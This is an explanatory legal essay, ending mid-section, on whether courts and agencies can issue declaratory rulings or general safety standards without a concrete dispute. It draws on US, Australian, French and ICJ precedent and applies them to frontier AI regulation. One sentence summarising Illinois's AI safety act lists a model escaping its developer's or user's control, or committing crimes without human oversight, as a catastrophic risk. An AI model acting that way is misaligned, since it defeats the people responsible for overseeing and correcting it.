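# Can courts and agencies set general standards without a concrete dispute? Declaratory rulings and frontier AI safety

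## What a declaratory ruling is and why a dispute usually comes first

A declaratory ruling is a decision by a court or government agency that states what the law requires without penalizing anyone or ordering anyone to act. US courts issue these decisions as declaratory judgments, and US agencies issue them as declaratory orders. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, calls its own declaratory rulings. Usually a concrete dispute comes first, in which identified parties disagree about how the law applies to known facts, and the decision settles the matter between them.

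It is less clear whether a court or agency may answer an abstract question, without a dispute, by setting a standard for a whole industry. This question now has practical importance for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The gravest harms people fear from these models, such as expert help with building a biological weapon, have not happened yet, and a legal system that acts only on injuries would act too late to prevent them. A general safety standard could be set earlier and would apply to a whole class of developers or models, including developers who took no part in the proceeding.

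Whether a body can set general standards without a concrete dispute depends on which body it is, the statute that gives it power, and how general the ruling is. Federal courts need a real dispute because they may not give advisory opinions. Federal agencies have more freedom, because a 1946 statute lets them issue a declaratory order merely to remove uncertainty. They have less freedom as the order becomes more general. An order clarifying one company's legal position is ordinary, but one that governs the conduct of an entire industry looks like a regulation, for which Congress has set a separate procedure.

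### Deciding cases and making rules

American law divides most agency decisions into adjudication and rulemaking. In adjudication, the agency applies the law to a case and issues an order. In rulemaking, it sets a general standard for the future, normally after notice and comment, which means it publishes a proposed rule and considers public comments before adopting a final one.

An order binds the parties to the case. Other companies will read it and expect similar treatment, but each can still argue that its own facts are different. A rule binds everyone who fits its description, including companies that never heard of the proceeding or did not exist at the time.

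Adjudication and rulemaking also produce different records. In a formal adjudication, which a statute requires an agency to decide on the record after a hearing, the U.S. Code's *Adjudications* section requires the agency to tell the parties what facts and law are at issue and to let them submit evidence and argument. The official who hears the evidence may not consult anyone privately about a disputed fact or work under the agency's investigators or prosecutors. Many adjudications are less formal, but their evidence still concerns particular people and events. A rulemaking record covers the industry as a whole, including what a safeguard costs, how often a type of accident happens, and what engineers expect in five years.

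Adjudication mostly applies existing law to past conduct, while a rule governs future conduct. This last distinction is the least clear, because a declaratory order often concerns something its petitioner only plans to do.

These differences largely explain why a dispute usually comes first. People with something to lose will find the facts and challenge the other side's version of them, and the decision applies only to those who had that chance. A narrow case also lets the decision-maker commit itself gradually. *Declaratory Orders* (2015), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies agency procedure, makes this last point while urging agencies to use such orders more. An agency that answers narrow questions on specific, uncontested facts can define the legal issue precisely and leave related issues open. If it later decides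 to write a rule, it can draw on those decisions.

### Four ways to answer the baker

Suppose a law requires a permit for every "commercial carrier". A baker delivers bread in her own van and does not know whether the law covers her.

She might petition the permit agency, describing the van, its weight and her delivery round. If the agency replies that she needs no permit on those facts, its reply is a **declaratory order**. She can rely on it, and it binds the agency. If she buys a truck and starts hauling flour for other bakeries, the order no longer protects her, because the facts have changed.

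Or the agency might write to her first, threatening a fine. She sues, and a court issues a **declaratory judgment** that the law does not cover her van. The judgment settles the two parties' rights without ordering either to do anything, but most agencies that lose such a case will drop the fine.

An **injunction** goes further because it is a command. The court orders the agency to stop pursuing her or, if she loses, orders her to keep the van off the road until she has a permit. Whoever disobeys is in contempt of court and risks punishment.

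If there were no baker, a governor worried about the law's wording might still ask the state's highest court whether "commercial carrier" includes delivery vans. Some state constitutions allow this. The court's reply would be an **advisory opinion**, because there is no dispute over a particular van and no party wins or loses.

None of these is yet a general standard. The agency would be declaring one if it answered the baker's petition by announcing that every business with a delivery van must fit a speed limiter. That would include the florist across the street, who never saw the petition and had no chance to explain that her van does not go above thirty miles an hour. Whether the announcement can bind her is a small version of the problem with declaring safety standards for frontier AI.

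### "Or remove uncertainty"

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, gives them the power to issue declaratory orders. Under 5 U.S.C. 554(e), an agency may issue one "to terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty". The agency acts "in its sound discretion", so it may refuse a petitioner's request. The order has "like effect as in the case of other orders", so it carries legal force, unlike a letter of advice.

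Congress let agencies issue declaratory rulings to resolve uncertainty as well as controversy, and most of the room for argument is over "uncertainty". An agency that ends a controversy between two sides is doing roughly what a court does, but uncertainty can exist without an opponent. A company can be uncertain about a product it has not built, and a whole industry can be uncertain about a statute that nobody has ever enforced against it. On a broad reading, the provision lets an agency settle any open question about the law it administers, for everyone at once. On a narrow reading, it covers only a particular person's uncertainty about that person's own facts, because it appears in a section about adjudication.

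The Administrative Conference of the United States is closer to the narrow reading on the most important question here, whom a declaratory order binds. It describes the order as a type of adjudication that binds the agency and the named party, and only on the facts the order assumes. For everyone else, it is non-binding guidance. The agency may change its position in a later proceeding if it explains why, and a court may review both the order and a refusal to issue one.

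That still gives the named party more than informal guidance would. Policy statements and similar documents generally do not bind even the agency that wrote them, so a company that relies on one can suffer badly if the agency changes its mind after a deal has closed.

The recommendations are broader on subject matter. Agencies may use declaratory orders to interpret their own statutes, define terms of art, settle whether something falls within their authority, or address preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Such questions rarely concern only one company. Where a matter is "one of broad interest or general policy", the agency should open the proceeding to broad public participation. The Conference therefore expected some declaratory orders to involve general policy, but it did not suggest that they would bind the general public.

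Under this account, if an agency had a statute to interpret, it could tell one named AI developer, on stated facts, that existing law requires the developer to test a model before release. Every other developer would take note. They would not breach the order by ignoring it, but the agency could bring a case against them under the same statute. The recommendations are advice to agencies, not law, so they do not settle whether a court would let an agency go further.

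### What a safety standard for frontier AI might contain

A general standard first needs a scope. Most proposals define it by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024-era paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the trade-offs. The paper describes compute thresholds as easy to measure and verify, and developers can estimate the figure before training starts. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and as training methods improve, a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. A capability threshold tracks risk more closely, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether the standard applies to it.

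The standard might then require an outside evaluator to test any model above the threshold before release. If the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to hold it back until safeguards were in place. Throughout, the developer would have to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them would have the model.

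Each of these requirements depends on a technical choice. Somebody must decide who counts as a competent evaluator, what test result amounts to expert-level help, and how strong an attacker the security must withstand. As in the baker example, a single developer's petition would provide facts about that developer's models but little about anyone else's.

### What the law already requires in December 2026

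Federal law imposes no safety duty specific to frontier models on their developers, and the existing federal framework is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it leaves agencies' existing statutory powers unchanged. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*,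 note that the order contemplates no penalty for developers who don't participate, but they expect that those developers may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had still not published the framework on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. By then, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, under separate agreements that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes as voluntary.

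On September 29, executives of six companies signed an accord with the White House. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A laboratory that starts up next year will not have signed it, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* asks what would happen if such a newcomer ignored it. A general standard would apply to the new laboratory as soon as it started up.

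The binding duties come from three states, and as of December 2026 only California's are in force. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act got its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Its disclosure and whistleblower provisions start on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

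All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections as their common features. Only Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* illustrates how much a legislature can specify and how much it may still leave open. It addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits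 without meaningful human oversight, or from the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for those penalties.

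Under the act, a large developer writes a framework describing how it defines dangerous capabilities, secures its weights and uses outside evaluators, and must then comply with it. The auditor checks compliance, but the act itself sets no capability threshold. California and New York take the same approach to frameworks. A federal standard that named a threshold and required a model to pass an outside test before release would therefore require more than any of the three states does.

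Illinois also lets a developer satisfy the act by meeting a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. The federal document's requirements for incident reporting and outside audits must be at least as strict in substance as the state's own. A developer that chooses this route violates Illinois law if it falls short of the federal document. A declaratory order that only guides most developers under federal law might therefore bind some of them under state law, if Illinois designated it.

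## The case for making courts wait for a real dispute

Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies". Federal judges have long read those words to mean that they must wait until somebody brings a real dispute, even when the legal question is urgent and everyone wants an answer. The best defence of this position comes from cases in which judges declined to answer questions they could have answered.

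### President Washington's questions

In 1793 France was at war with Britain and Spain, and the United States was trying to stay neutral. On July 18, Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson wrote to the justices of the Supreme Court that the war kept raising hard questions about treaties and international law, often in circumstances where no court could hear them (*The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*). He asked whether the President could have their advice and, if so, on which "abstract questions". According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *This Day in Supreme Court History*, he enclosed 29 questions. The first was whether the treaties with France gave French citizens a right to fit out warships in American ports.

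The request was fairly ordinary. English judges advised the monarch and the House of Lords, several state constitutions provided for advisory opinions, and Chief Justice John Jay had already given Washington his opinion on other legal matters. But on August 8 Jay and four other justices declined. They cited the separation of the three branches of government, which check one another, and their own position as judges of a court of last resort. They added that the Constitution lets the President ask department heads for opinions, and that its drafters seemed to have deliberately limited this power to the executive branch.

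The justices called these "strong arguments against the Propriety" of answering, which is weaker than saying the Constitution forbade it. They did not explain why it mattered that theirs was the last court. It probably mattered because a dispute over a French warship might have reached them later, when they had already committed themselves and no higher court could correct them. The National Archives' *Letter from the Justices of the Supreme Court to President George Washington* credits this cautious refusal with effectively setting the precedent against advisory opinions.

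### A lawsuit that Congress arranged

The refusal became a rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Muskrat v. United States* (1911). A 1902 statute had provided for dividing the Cherokee Nation's lands and funds among its enrolled citizens. Later statutes let more children enroll, which reduced the shares of everyone already enrolled, and extended the restrictions on selling land. Congress wanted a ruling on whether the later statutes were constitutional, so in 1907 it authorized four named Cherokee citizens to sue the United States and told the Attorney General to defend the suits. If the plaintiffs won, their lawyers' fees would be paid from Treasury funds that belonged to the Cherokee beneficiaries.

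The Court ordered the suits dismissed. The United States was the defendant, but it had no interest opposed to that of the plaintiffs, who were claiming neither property nor compensation from it. Nobody could have enforced the judgment, and it would not have bound private parties who later litigated the same question. It would only have been an opinion about legislation, and Congress had no power to demand one.

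The plaintiffs had a real stake in the outcome. William Brown and Levi Gritts held land that they could not freely sell, and each newly enrolled child reduced David Muskrat's share. But the children had the most to lose if Muskrat won, and nobody had made them defendants. The justices also accepted that the same constitutional questions might reach them through suits between individuals, and that they would then have to decide them.

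### From a disability claim to a drug patent

For some time the U.S. Supreme Court doubted whether Article III allowed declaratory judgments, since a declaratory judgment orders nobody to do anything. It agreed to review one from a state court in 1933. Congress passed the federal Declaratory Judgment Act the next year, and the Court upheld it in *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Haworth* (1937).

Edwin Haworth had five life insurance policies with Aetna. He stopped paying the premiums, claiming that he was totally and permanently disabled, which under the policies would have excused him from paying. Aetna replied that he was not disabled and the policies had lapsed. Haworth repeated his claim for years, with doctors' certificates, but never sued. Aetna had to hold more than $20,000 in reserve, and its witnesses might die before any trial. So it sued Haworth for a declaration that it owed him almost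 nothing.

Chief Justice Hughes set out a test in the case. A controversy must be "definite and concrete" and concern the legal relations of parties with opposing legal interests. It must also be real and substantial, and a court must be able to settle it conclusively with specific relief. A court may not give "an opinion advising what the law would be upon a hypothetical state of facts".

Haworth's lawyer objected that a man's health is a "mutable fact", so any ruling on it might soon be out of date. Hughes answered that Haworth's condition when he stopped paying was definite, and that whether the policies were still in force depended on whether he was disabled then. A later recovery would be a separate matter.

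The Court loosened the test seventy years later in *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), which Open Casebook's *Declaratory Judgment* reprints. The drugmaker MedImmune earned more than 80 percent of its sales revenue from Synagis, which prevents respiratory disease in infants. Genentech, which already licensed patent rights to MedImmune, wrote to say that a new patent covered Synagis and that royalties were due. MedImmune believed the patent was invalid. But if it refused to pay and then lost an infringement suit, it might owe triple damages and have to stop selling the drug. So it paid under protest and asked a court to declare that it owed nothing.

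The lower courts dismissed the claim, reasoning that a licensee that keeps paying has no reason to fear a suit. The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. It applied a test from a 1941 case, which asks whether, under all the circumstances, there is a substantial controversy "of sufficient immediacy and reality". The Court had never required people to break a law before challenging the government's threat to enforce it, and it applied similar reasoning to a threat from a private company.

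Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that MedImmune was seeking an advisory opinion on whether a defence would succeed if it stopped paying and Genentech then sued. He was right that the majority had gone further than *Aetna*. Still, the drug, the patent, the contract and the demand for money already existed, and only the breach was hypothetical.

Judges also enforce the need for a real dispute through two narrower doctrines. The first, **standing**, requires a person who sues to have a sufficient stake, usually an actual or imminent injury. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), a man wanted to distribute handbills at a shopping center despite a state law against it. The threat of prosecution gave him a stake that mere disapproval of the law would not have. He could therefore ask for a declaratory judgment without first handing out leaflets and risking arrest.

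**Ripeness** is the requirement that a question has developed far enough for a court to decide it. In *Willing v. Chicago Auditorium Association* (1928), a tenant wanted to replace an old auditorium with a commercial building without the landlords' consent. One landlord had disagreed with the tenant's reading of the lease, but only in a friendly private conversation a year before the suit, and the tenant had never approached the others. The Court found no controversy because nobody had wronged the tenant or threatened to. The *MedImmune* majority thought the result would be different today if the disagreement had been as lively as MedImmune's with Genentech. Even Edwin Borchard, the law professor who wrote the Declaratory Judgment Act, held that the danger to the plaintiff must be present and must not depend on hypothetical future events (quoted in Dickson, *Declaratory Remedies and Constitutional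 Change*, 1971). That test would be difficult to meet in a suit over a catastrophe that no AI system has yet caused.

### Australia and France

Australia's constitution refers to "matters" rather than "cases" or "controversies", but the country's judges reached much the same result. The High Court of Australia's *In re the Judiciary Act 1903-1920* (1921), usually called *In re Judiciary and Navigation Acts*, concerned a statute that let the Governor-General ask the court whether federal legislation was valid. The government used it to ask about parts of a new Navigation Act, which was not yet in force but would require shipowners to make major structural changes to their ships. Both the government and the shipowners wanted to know their legal position.

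The court refused, by five judges to one. The majority held that there could be no "matter" without "some immediate right, duty or liability" for the court to establish. Parliament could create new legal procedures, but it could not have the court declare the law "divorced from any attempt to administer that law". The government's lawyer had argued that the government wanted only advice, but the majority pointed out that the statute made the court's answer "final and conclusive".

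France has a different rule, which is stricter about general standards. Article 5 of the Civil Code, which Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024) reproduces from the official 1804 edition, forbids judges to decide the cases before them by laying down general rules. The American and Australian judges refused to answer without a dispute, but a French judge may not set a general rule even when there is one. Article 4 makes it a denial of justice to refuse to decide a case because the law is silent or obscure, so together the two articles make judges fill gaps in the law one case at a time.

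The ban was a reaction to the *parlements*, which were courts under the old monarchy, despite their name. They often issued general rulings because they saw themselves as sharing in the power to legislate, according to the French textbook *Institutions juridictionnelles*. Some of these rulings would now count as safety regulation. *La prohibition de l'arrêt de règlement*, a paper from a colloquium at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, describes how an official named Sartine asked the chief prosecutor to obtain such a ruling from the Paris *parlement* in the interest of public safety. The textbook gives a more modest modern example, in which a tribunal announced how it would conduct a certain procedure in future.

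### Four reasons for waiting

Behind these decisions are four separate reasons, and some are much better than others.

**Opposing parties usually sharpen the argument**, but courts already decide many things without an opponent. Even the Australian majority accepted that a court may act on one side's application, and Justice Higgins, who dissented, gave the example of an unopposed request to administer a dead person's estate. The court also heard ample argument in that case, from lawyers for the federal government, two states, a group of shipowners and the marine engineers, and the statute let it ask counsel to speak for any interest that had no lawyer. Higgins saw force in the argument that decisions without a live contest are less valuable, but he thought that drawback was for Parliament to weigh.

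Higgins has the stronger argument where the question is purely legal. But for an AI safety standard, appointed counsel would be a poor substitute for a real opponent, because a lawyer without a client has no engineers or test results.

Dickson considers it basic wisdom that judges are most likely to be right when they apply legal principles to specific facts. A general rule may sound sensible until somebody tries to apply it, as with the order to fit a speed limiter to a van that cannot go fast enough to need one.

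This reason is weakest in the famous refusals. A judge mostly has to read a text to decide whether a treaty let France arm ships in American ports, or whether Australia's parliament could pass a shipping law. The details of a safety standard for frontier AI, by contrast, depend on technical facts that keep changing. *Aetna* suggests that a court could decide whether one model met an existing legal duty on the day its developer released it. But to write a rule for every later model, the court would have to rely on the kind of changing facts that worried Haworth's lawyer.

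**Legislatures should make general rules.** A legislature or an agency can take up a problem on its own initiative, gather facts from anywhere and revise its rules with experience. A court has only the record the parties give it, and Dickson thinks it would be "utterly impractical" for judges to consider everything a legislative committee would. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Muskrat* also raised a democratic objection, quoting an earlier warning that "a party beaten in the legislature" should not be able to move the fight to court through a friendly lawsuit.

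These concerns may be valid, but making judges wait for a dispute does surprisingly little to address them. Judges constantly make general law through precedent. Dickson's own examples, the Supreme Court's decisions on electoral districts and school segregation, began with real plaintiffs and grievances and led to a "one man, one vote" formula for legislatures across the country and to federal judges supervising local school boards. Dickson blamed the later difficulties on judges who had taken over the work of legislators and school administrators, but the presence of a dispute had not kept the rulings narrow. Article 5 of the French code addresses the problem much more directly. The argument also has little force against an agency that a legislature has authorized to make rules.

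**A ruling should not bind people who had no chance to be heard.** In *Muskrat* the justices thought their judgment would be mere opinion partly because they assumed it would not bind outsiders. In the Australian case, Victoria's lawyer, Owen Dixon, argued that Parliament was seeking an answer that would bind everyone for all time. Higgins disagreed. He considered it a first principle of justice that a proceeding cannot settle the rights of anyone who had no chance to take part, and he read the statute accordingly. In his view the answer would have great authority, and other courts would follow it until a higher court overruled it. But the same is true of a decision between A and B when C later sues D, and C or D may still argue that the decision was wrong.

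Higgins's reply deals with the unfairness but makes the ruling less general. Suppose a court declared a safety standard in a case between two AI developers. If a third developer could still contest the standard, it would not yet cover the industry, and if the third developer could not, it would have acquired a legal duty without a hearing. A statute also binds people who took no part in passing it, but they can vote against the legislators who did, and agencies normally give notice and invite comment before making a rule. Better lawyers and better evidence would not solve this problem for a court, so it is the strongest reason for waiting.

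### Having to "bet the farm"

Making courts wait for a dispute can be hard on people who need an answer, because they may have to break a law and risk punishment to find out whether it is valid or applies at all.

The declaratory judgment exists largely to deal with this dilemma. The *MedImmune* majority recalled *Terrace v. Thompson* (1923), in which a state threatened a landowner with fines and the forfeiture of his farm if he leased it to a foreigner. The Court let him challenge the law before he signed anything, so he did not have to "bet the farm", as Justice Scalia later put it. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Court described relief from this dilemma as the purpose of the Declaratory Judgment Act. Borchard argued, in a passage Dickson also quotes, that a court can determine legal rights just as well before anyone acts as afterwards, when one side may have "irretrievably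 shattered the status quo".

An AI developer could benefit in the same way. Suppose it planned to release a model, believed that Illinois's safety act did not cover it, and faced a genuine threat of enforcement from the state's attorney general. It might be able to ask a court whether the act applied before releasing the model, instead of releasing it and waiting for a penalty claim. A declaration under the federal act has the force of a final judgment, and the court may grant further relief against the losing side if necessary.

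This solution has limits. The act provides that a court "may" declare the parties' rights, so judges have wide discretion to decline. A developer whose regulator had threatened nothing might be turned away, as the tenant with the unwanted auditorium was. Governments that want guidance for themselves get even less help. Washington had no opponent to sue, and Australia's ministers could not find out whether their shipping law was valid before they brought it into force. Higgins thought legislators might one day want "preventive law as well as ... preventive medicine", with court proceedings held before the doubtful step was taken.

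Declaratory judgments have a more basic limit in AI safety. They help people who would otherwise have to give up a right or risk prosecution for exercising it. Someone who fears injury from another company's model does not face that choice, and a court can declare only the rights that person already has. If existing law does not require the developer to take a precaution, an earlier hearing will not create that duty.

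## The case for letting courts and similar bodies answer abstract questions

American federal judges and Australian judges wait for a dispute because of the wording of their constitutions. Canada's cabinet, by contrast, can ask the country's Supreme Court whether a bill is constitutional before Parliament votes on it, and the United Nations can ask the International Court of Justice what international law requires of every country. Canadian and Australian judges inherited the same English legal tradition, so the difference comes from what a constitution, statute or treaty allows rather than from the nature of judging.

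The main argument for allowing abstract questions is that waiting for a concrete dispute can mean waiting too long. A dispute over a nuclear attack, for example, would reach a court only after the attack. Allowing these questions still leaves concerns that the body answering them will have too few facts and won't hear from everyone affected, and such bodies have handled these concerns better in some cases than in others.

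### How a question reaches The Hague

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the main court of the United Nations. It decides disputes between countries that accept its authority. Article 65 of its Statute also lets it give an advisory opinion on "any legal question" to a body that the UN Charter authorizes to ask. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question. A specialized agency such as the World Health Organization (WHO) needs the Assembly's authorization and may ask only about matters within the scope of its activities. No single government, company or citizen can request an opinion.

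Citizens can still lobby the bodies that have the power to request an opinion, and the nuclear weapons case began that way. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026), a physicians' group concentrated on the weapons' health effects while a lawyers' group pushed for a resolution in the General Assembly. The WHO sent its question to the court in 1993. In December 1994 the Assembly voted, by 78 to 43 with 38 abstentions, to ask the court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance".

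The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) lists the steps that followed. The UN Secretary-General sent the court the resolution and a file of relevant documents. The court's registrar notified every country with a right to appear. The judges set one deadline for written statements and a later one for comments on other countries' statements. Twenty-eight countries filed statements, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Twenty-two spoke at public hearings in the autumn of 1995, where the judges questioned some of the speakers. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki appeared for Japan. The court issued its opinion on July 8, 1996, about nineteen months after the Assembly's vote.

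The judges therefore heard from committed opponents even though they had no dispute in front of them. The nuclear powers were defending the basis of their military strategy, so they had as much reason as any litigant to look for weaknesses in the other side's argument.

### "Abstract or otherwise"

The United States argued that the question was vague and abstract, and that an answer would give the Assembly no practical help and might undermine progress on disarmament. Britain, France, Germany and others made similar objections.

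The judges replied that the countries objecting to the lack of a specific dispute were applying a requirement from a different kind of proceeding. An advisory opinion gives legal advice to the body that asked for it, so it does not require a dispute between countries. The court had held since 1948 that it may answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise". Some countries feared that it would have to speculate, but the judges answered that they would only be applying legal rules and would not need to write "scenarios", study types of nuclear weapon or evaluate contested technical information. They left it to the Assembly to decide whether an opinion would be useful. They also denied that they would be making law, since the court "states the existing law", even if it must sometimes specify that law's scope or note its general trend.

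On this approach the court may refuse only for "compelling reasons", and it had never found any. Its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, once declined to answer a question about Eastern Carelia, partly because the question concerned an existing dispute and one of the countries involved objected and would not take part. In *Muskrat*, by contrast, the American justices refused because the parties had no real dispute.

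Thirteen of the fourteen judges agreed to answer, but their answer lends the objectors some support. They agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorizes nuclear weapons and that any use must comply with the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict. They found no comprehensive ban, by eleven votes to three. They split seven to seven on the central point, and the President's casting vote decided that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but that the court could not say whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a country's survival at stake.

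The judges gave two reasons for stopping there: the current state of the law and the facts available to them. Britain had argued that a low-yield nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas might kill comparatively few civilians. The judges noted that no country defending such limited use had said what circumstances would justify it, or shown that it would not escalate into an all-out nuclear exchange. Scenarios would have provided this information, but the judges had said they would answer without them.

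The court could answer the abstract question as far as it depended on legal texts and principles, but not where it depended on what a weapon would do in practice. A court would probably reach that limit much sooner with a question about what an AI model can do.

### The wrong organization asked

On the same day, the ICJ refused, by eleven votes to three, to answer a question from the WHO. The WHO had asked whether a country that used nuclear weapons would breach its legal obligations, including those under the WHO constitution, given the effects on health and the environment.

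The court refused the WHO's request because the question fell outside the agency's activities, not because it was abstract. The United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* explains that a specialized agency must be authorized to ask for opinions, and that its question must be a legal one and arise within the scope of its activities. The WHO met the first two conditions but not the third. Its work is to deal with the health effects of a nuclear attack, and it would have to plan for casualties and treat the injured in the same way whether or not the attack was legal. The judges relied on a "principle of speciality", under which an international organization has only the powers its member states gave it and any others it needs to do its job. Questions about armaments and the use of force were for other parts of the UN.

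Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that health authorities have to plan and prevent as well as treat, and that the WHO needed the legal answer for that purpose. The majority's distinction looks rather formal, given that the General Assembly got an answer to a similar question the same day. But Judge Oda noted that the WHO's own legal counsel had repeatedly advised that the question was outside the organization's competence.

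Judge Oda thought the court should give advisory opinions only where there is a conflict or dispute, which is close to the American view. He was the only judge who voted against answering the General Assembly.

The WHO's failure matters for AI because several UN agencies have an interest in the technology. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, works on technical standards. If it asked the ICJ whether countries must prevent the release of dangerous models, it would have to show that the legality of a release affects its own work. The General Assembly would not have to show this.

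### The climate opinion

The ICJ came closest to declaring a general safety standard in its 2025 opinion on climate change. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the campaign for the opinion began in 2019 with a group of law students in the Pacific. The students persuaded their governments to support it, and Vanuatu led a coalition of small island countries at the UN. The General Assembly adopted the request for the opinion without a vote on March 29, 2023.

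The Assembly asked what international law requires countries to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow when a country's acts or omissions cause significant harm. It did not name a country or an incident. Ninety-six countries took part in two weeks of hearings. The court answered unanimously on July 23, 2025. The American Society of International Law counts this as the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in nearly 80 years.

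The full text, in the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), bases much of the answer on a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Customary law consists of general practices that countries follow because they regard them as legally required, and it applies even to countries that have not joined the climate treaties. The duty grew out of rulings in concrete disputes, and the judges in 2025 could answer a very general question partly because they had those rulings to draw on. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that damaged property in the United States. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that no country may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other countries.

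The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has happened yet. To assess the risk, a country must consider the likelihood and severity of the harm and the cumulative effect of activities that would be harmless on their own. It must then act with due diligence. This is a standard of conduct, so a country that takes all the measures it reasonably can may have met it even if harm follows. The standard becomes more demanding as the potential harm becomes more likely or more serious.

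The judges described in some detail what due diligence involves. A country must have laws that cover private companies as well as public bodies, and must monitor and enforce compliance. It must actively look for scientific information about the risk, use readily available technology to reduce it, and take account of current international standards, including some non-binding ones. It must assess the effects of particularly significant projects in advance, and sometimes notify and consult other countries. A rich country must do more than a poor one. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay, because a country that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" has not been diligent.

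These requirements describe the kind of system a government needs, but they do not set an emissions limit. The opinion is most specific where a treaty already supplied the detail. Under the Paris Agreement, for instance, the judges identified 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal and held that each country's climate plan must represent its highest possible ambition. They left causation, compensation and the conduct of particular countries to be judged case by case. No treaty sets comparable targets for frontier AI, so an opinion on AI would have to rely much more on the general duty.

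The court was also fortunate in its evidence, which came mainly from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a scientific body with 195 member countries. Representatives of those countries review each summary for policymakers line by line. Participants agreed that the reports were the best available science, so the judges did not have to choose between rival experts, and they avoided the trouble their predecessors had with low-yield weapons. The evidence on AI risk is newer and much more contested.

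### What happens when a country disagrees

An ICJ advisory opinion does not bind anyone. Countries that bring a dispute to the court agree to accept its judgment, but no country gives that consent in an advisory case. The duties the court identifies may well be binding, because they come from treaties and customary law, but a country can still argue that the court misread the law.

That is why supporters of the climate opinion went back to the General Assembly. On May 20, 2026, it adopted a resolution that welcomed the opinion as an authoritative contribution to clarifying existing law and called on countries to comply with their obligations. The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to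 report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance, and it will return to the subject in 2028.

Northeastern University School of Law argues that the vote on the resolution matters because international law depends on consent, and 141 governments have now accepted the court's account of the law. The American delegate objected that the resolution treated non-binding conclusions as if they created obligations, and she called the court's approach an overreach into national sovereignty.

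Both have a point. A government that voted for the resolution will find it awkward to deny the duty later, and lawyers can cite the opinion in national courts. But the opponents include the world's three largest oil producers, whose cooperation would matter a great deal. The Assembly divided over the answer, although nobody had forced a vote on the question in 2023.

Like the ICJ, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can answer abstract legal questions. Dimitrakos's *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) reviews the opinion the tribunal gave on May 21, 2024, on countries' climate obligations. A commission of small island states requested the opinion. Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu had set up the commission by treaty in 2021 and given it the power to ask. A list of who may request opinions can therefore be easier to extend than it looks, although the tribunal's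 opinions must concern the law of the sea.

### Canada's references

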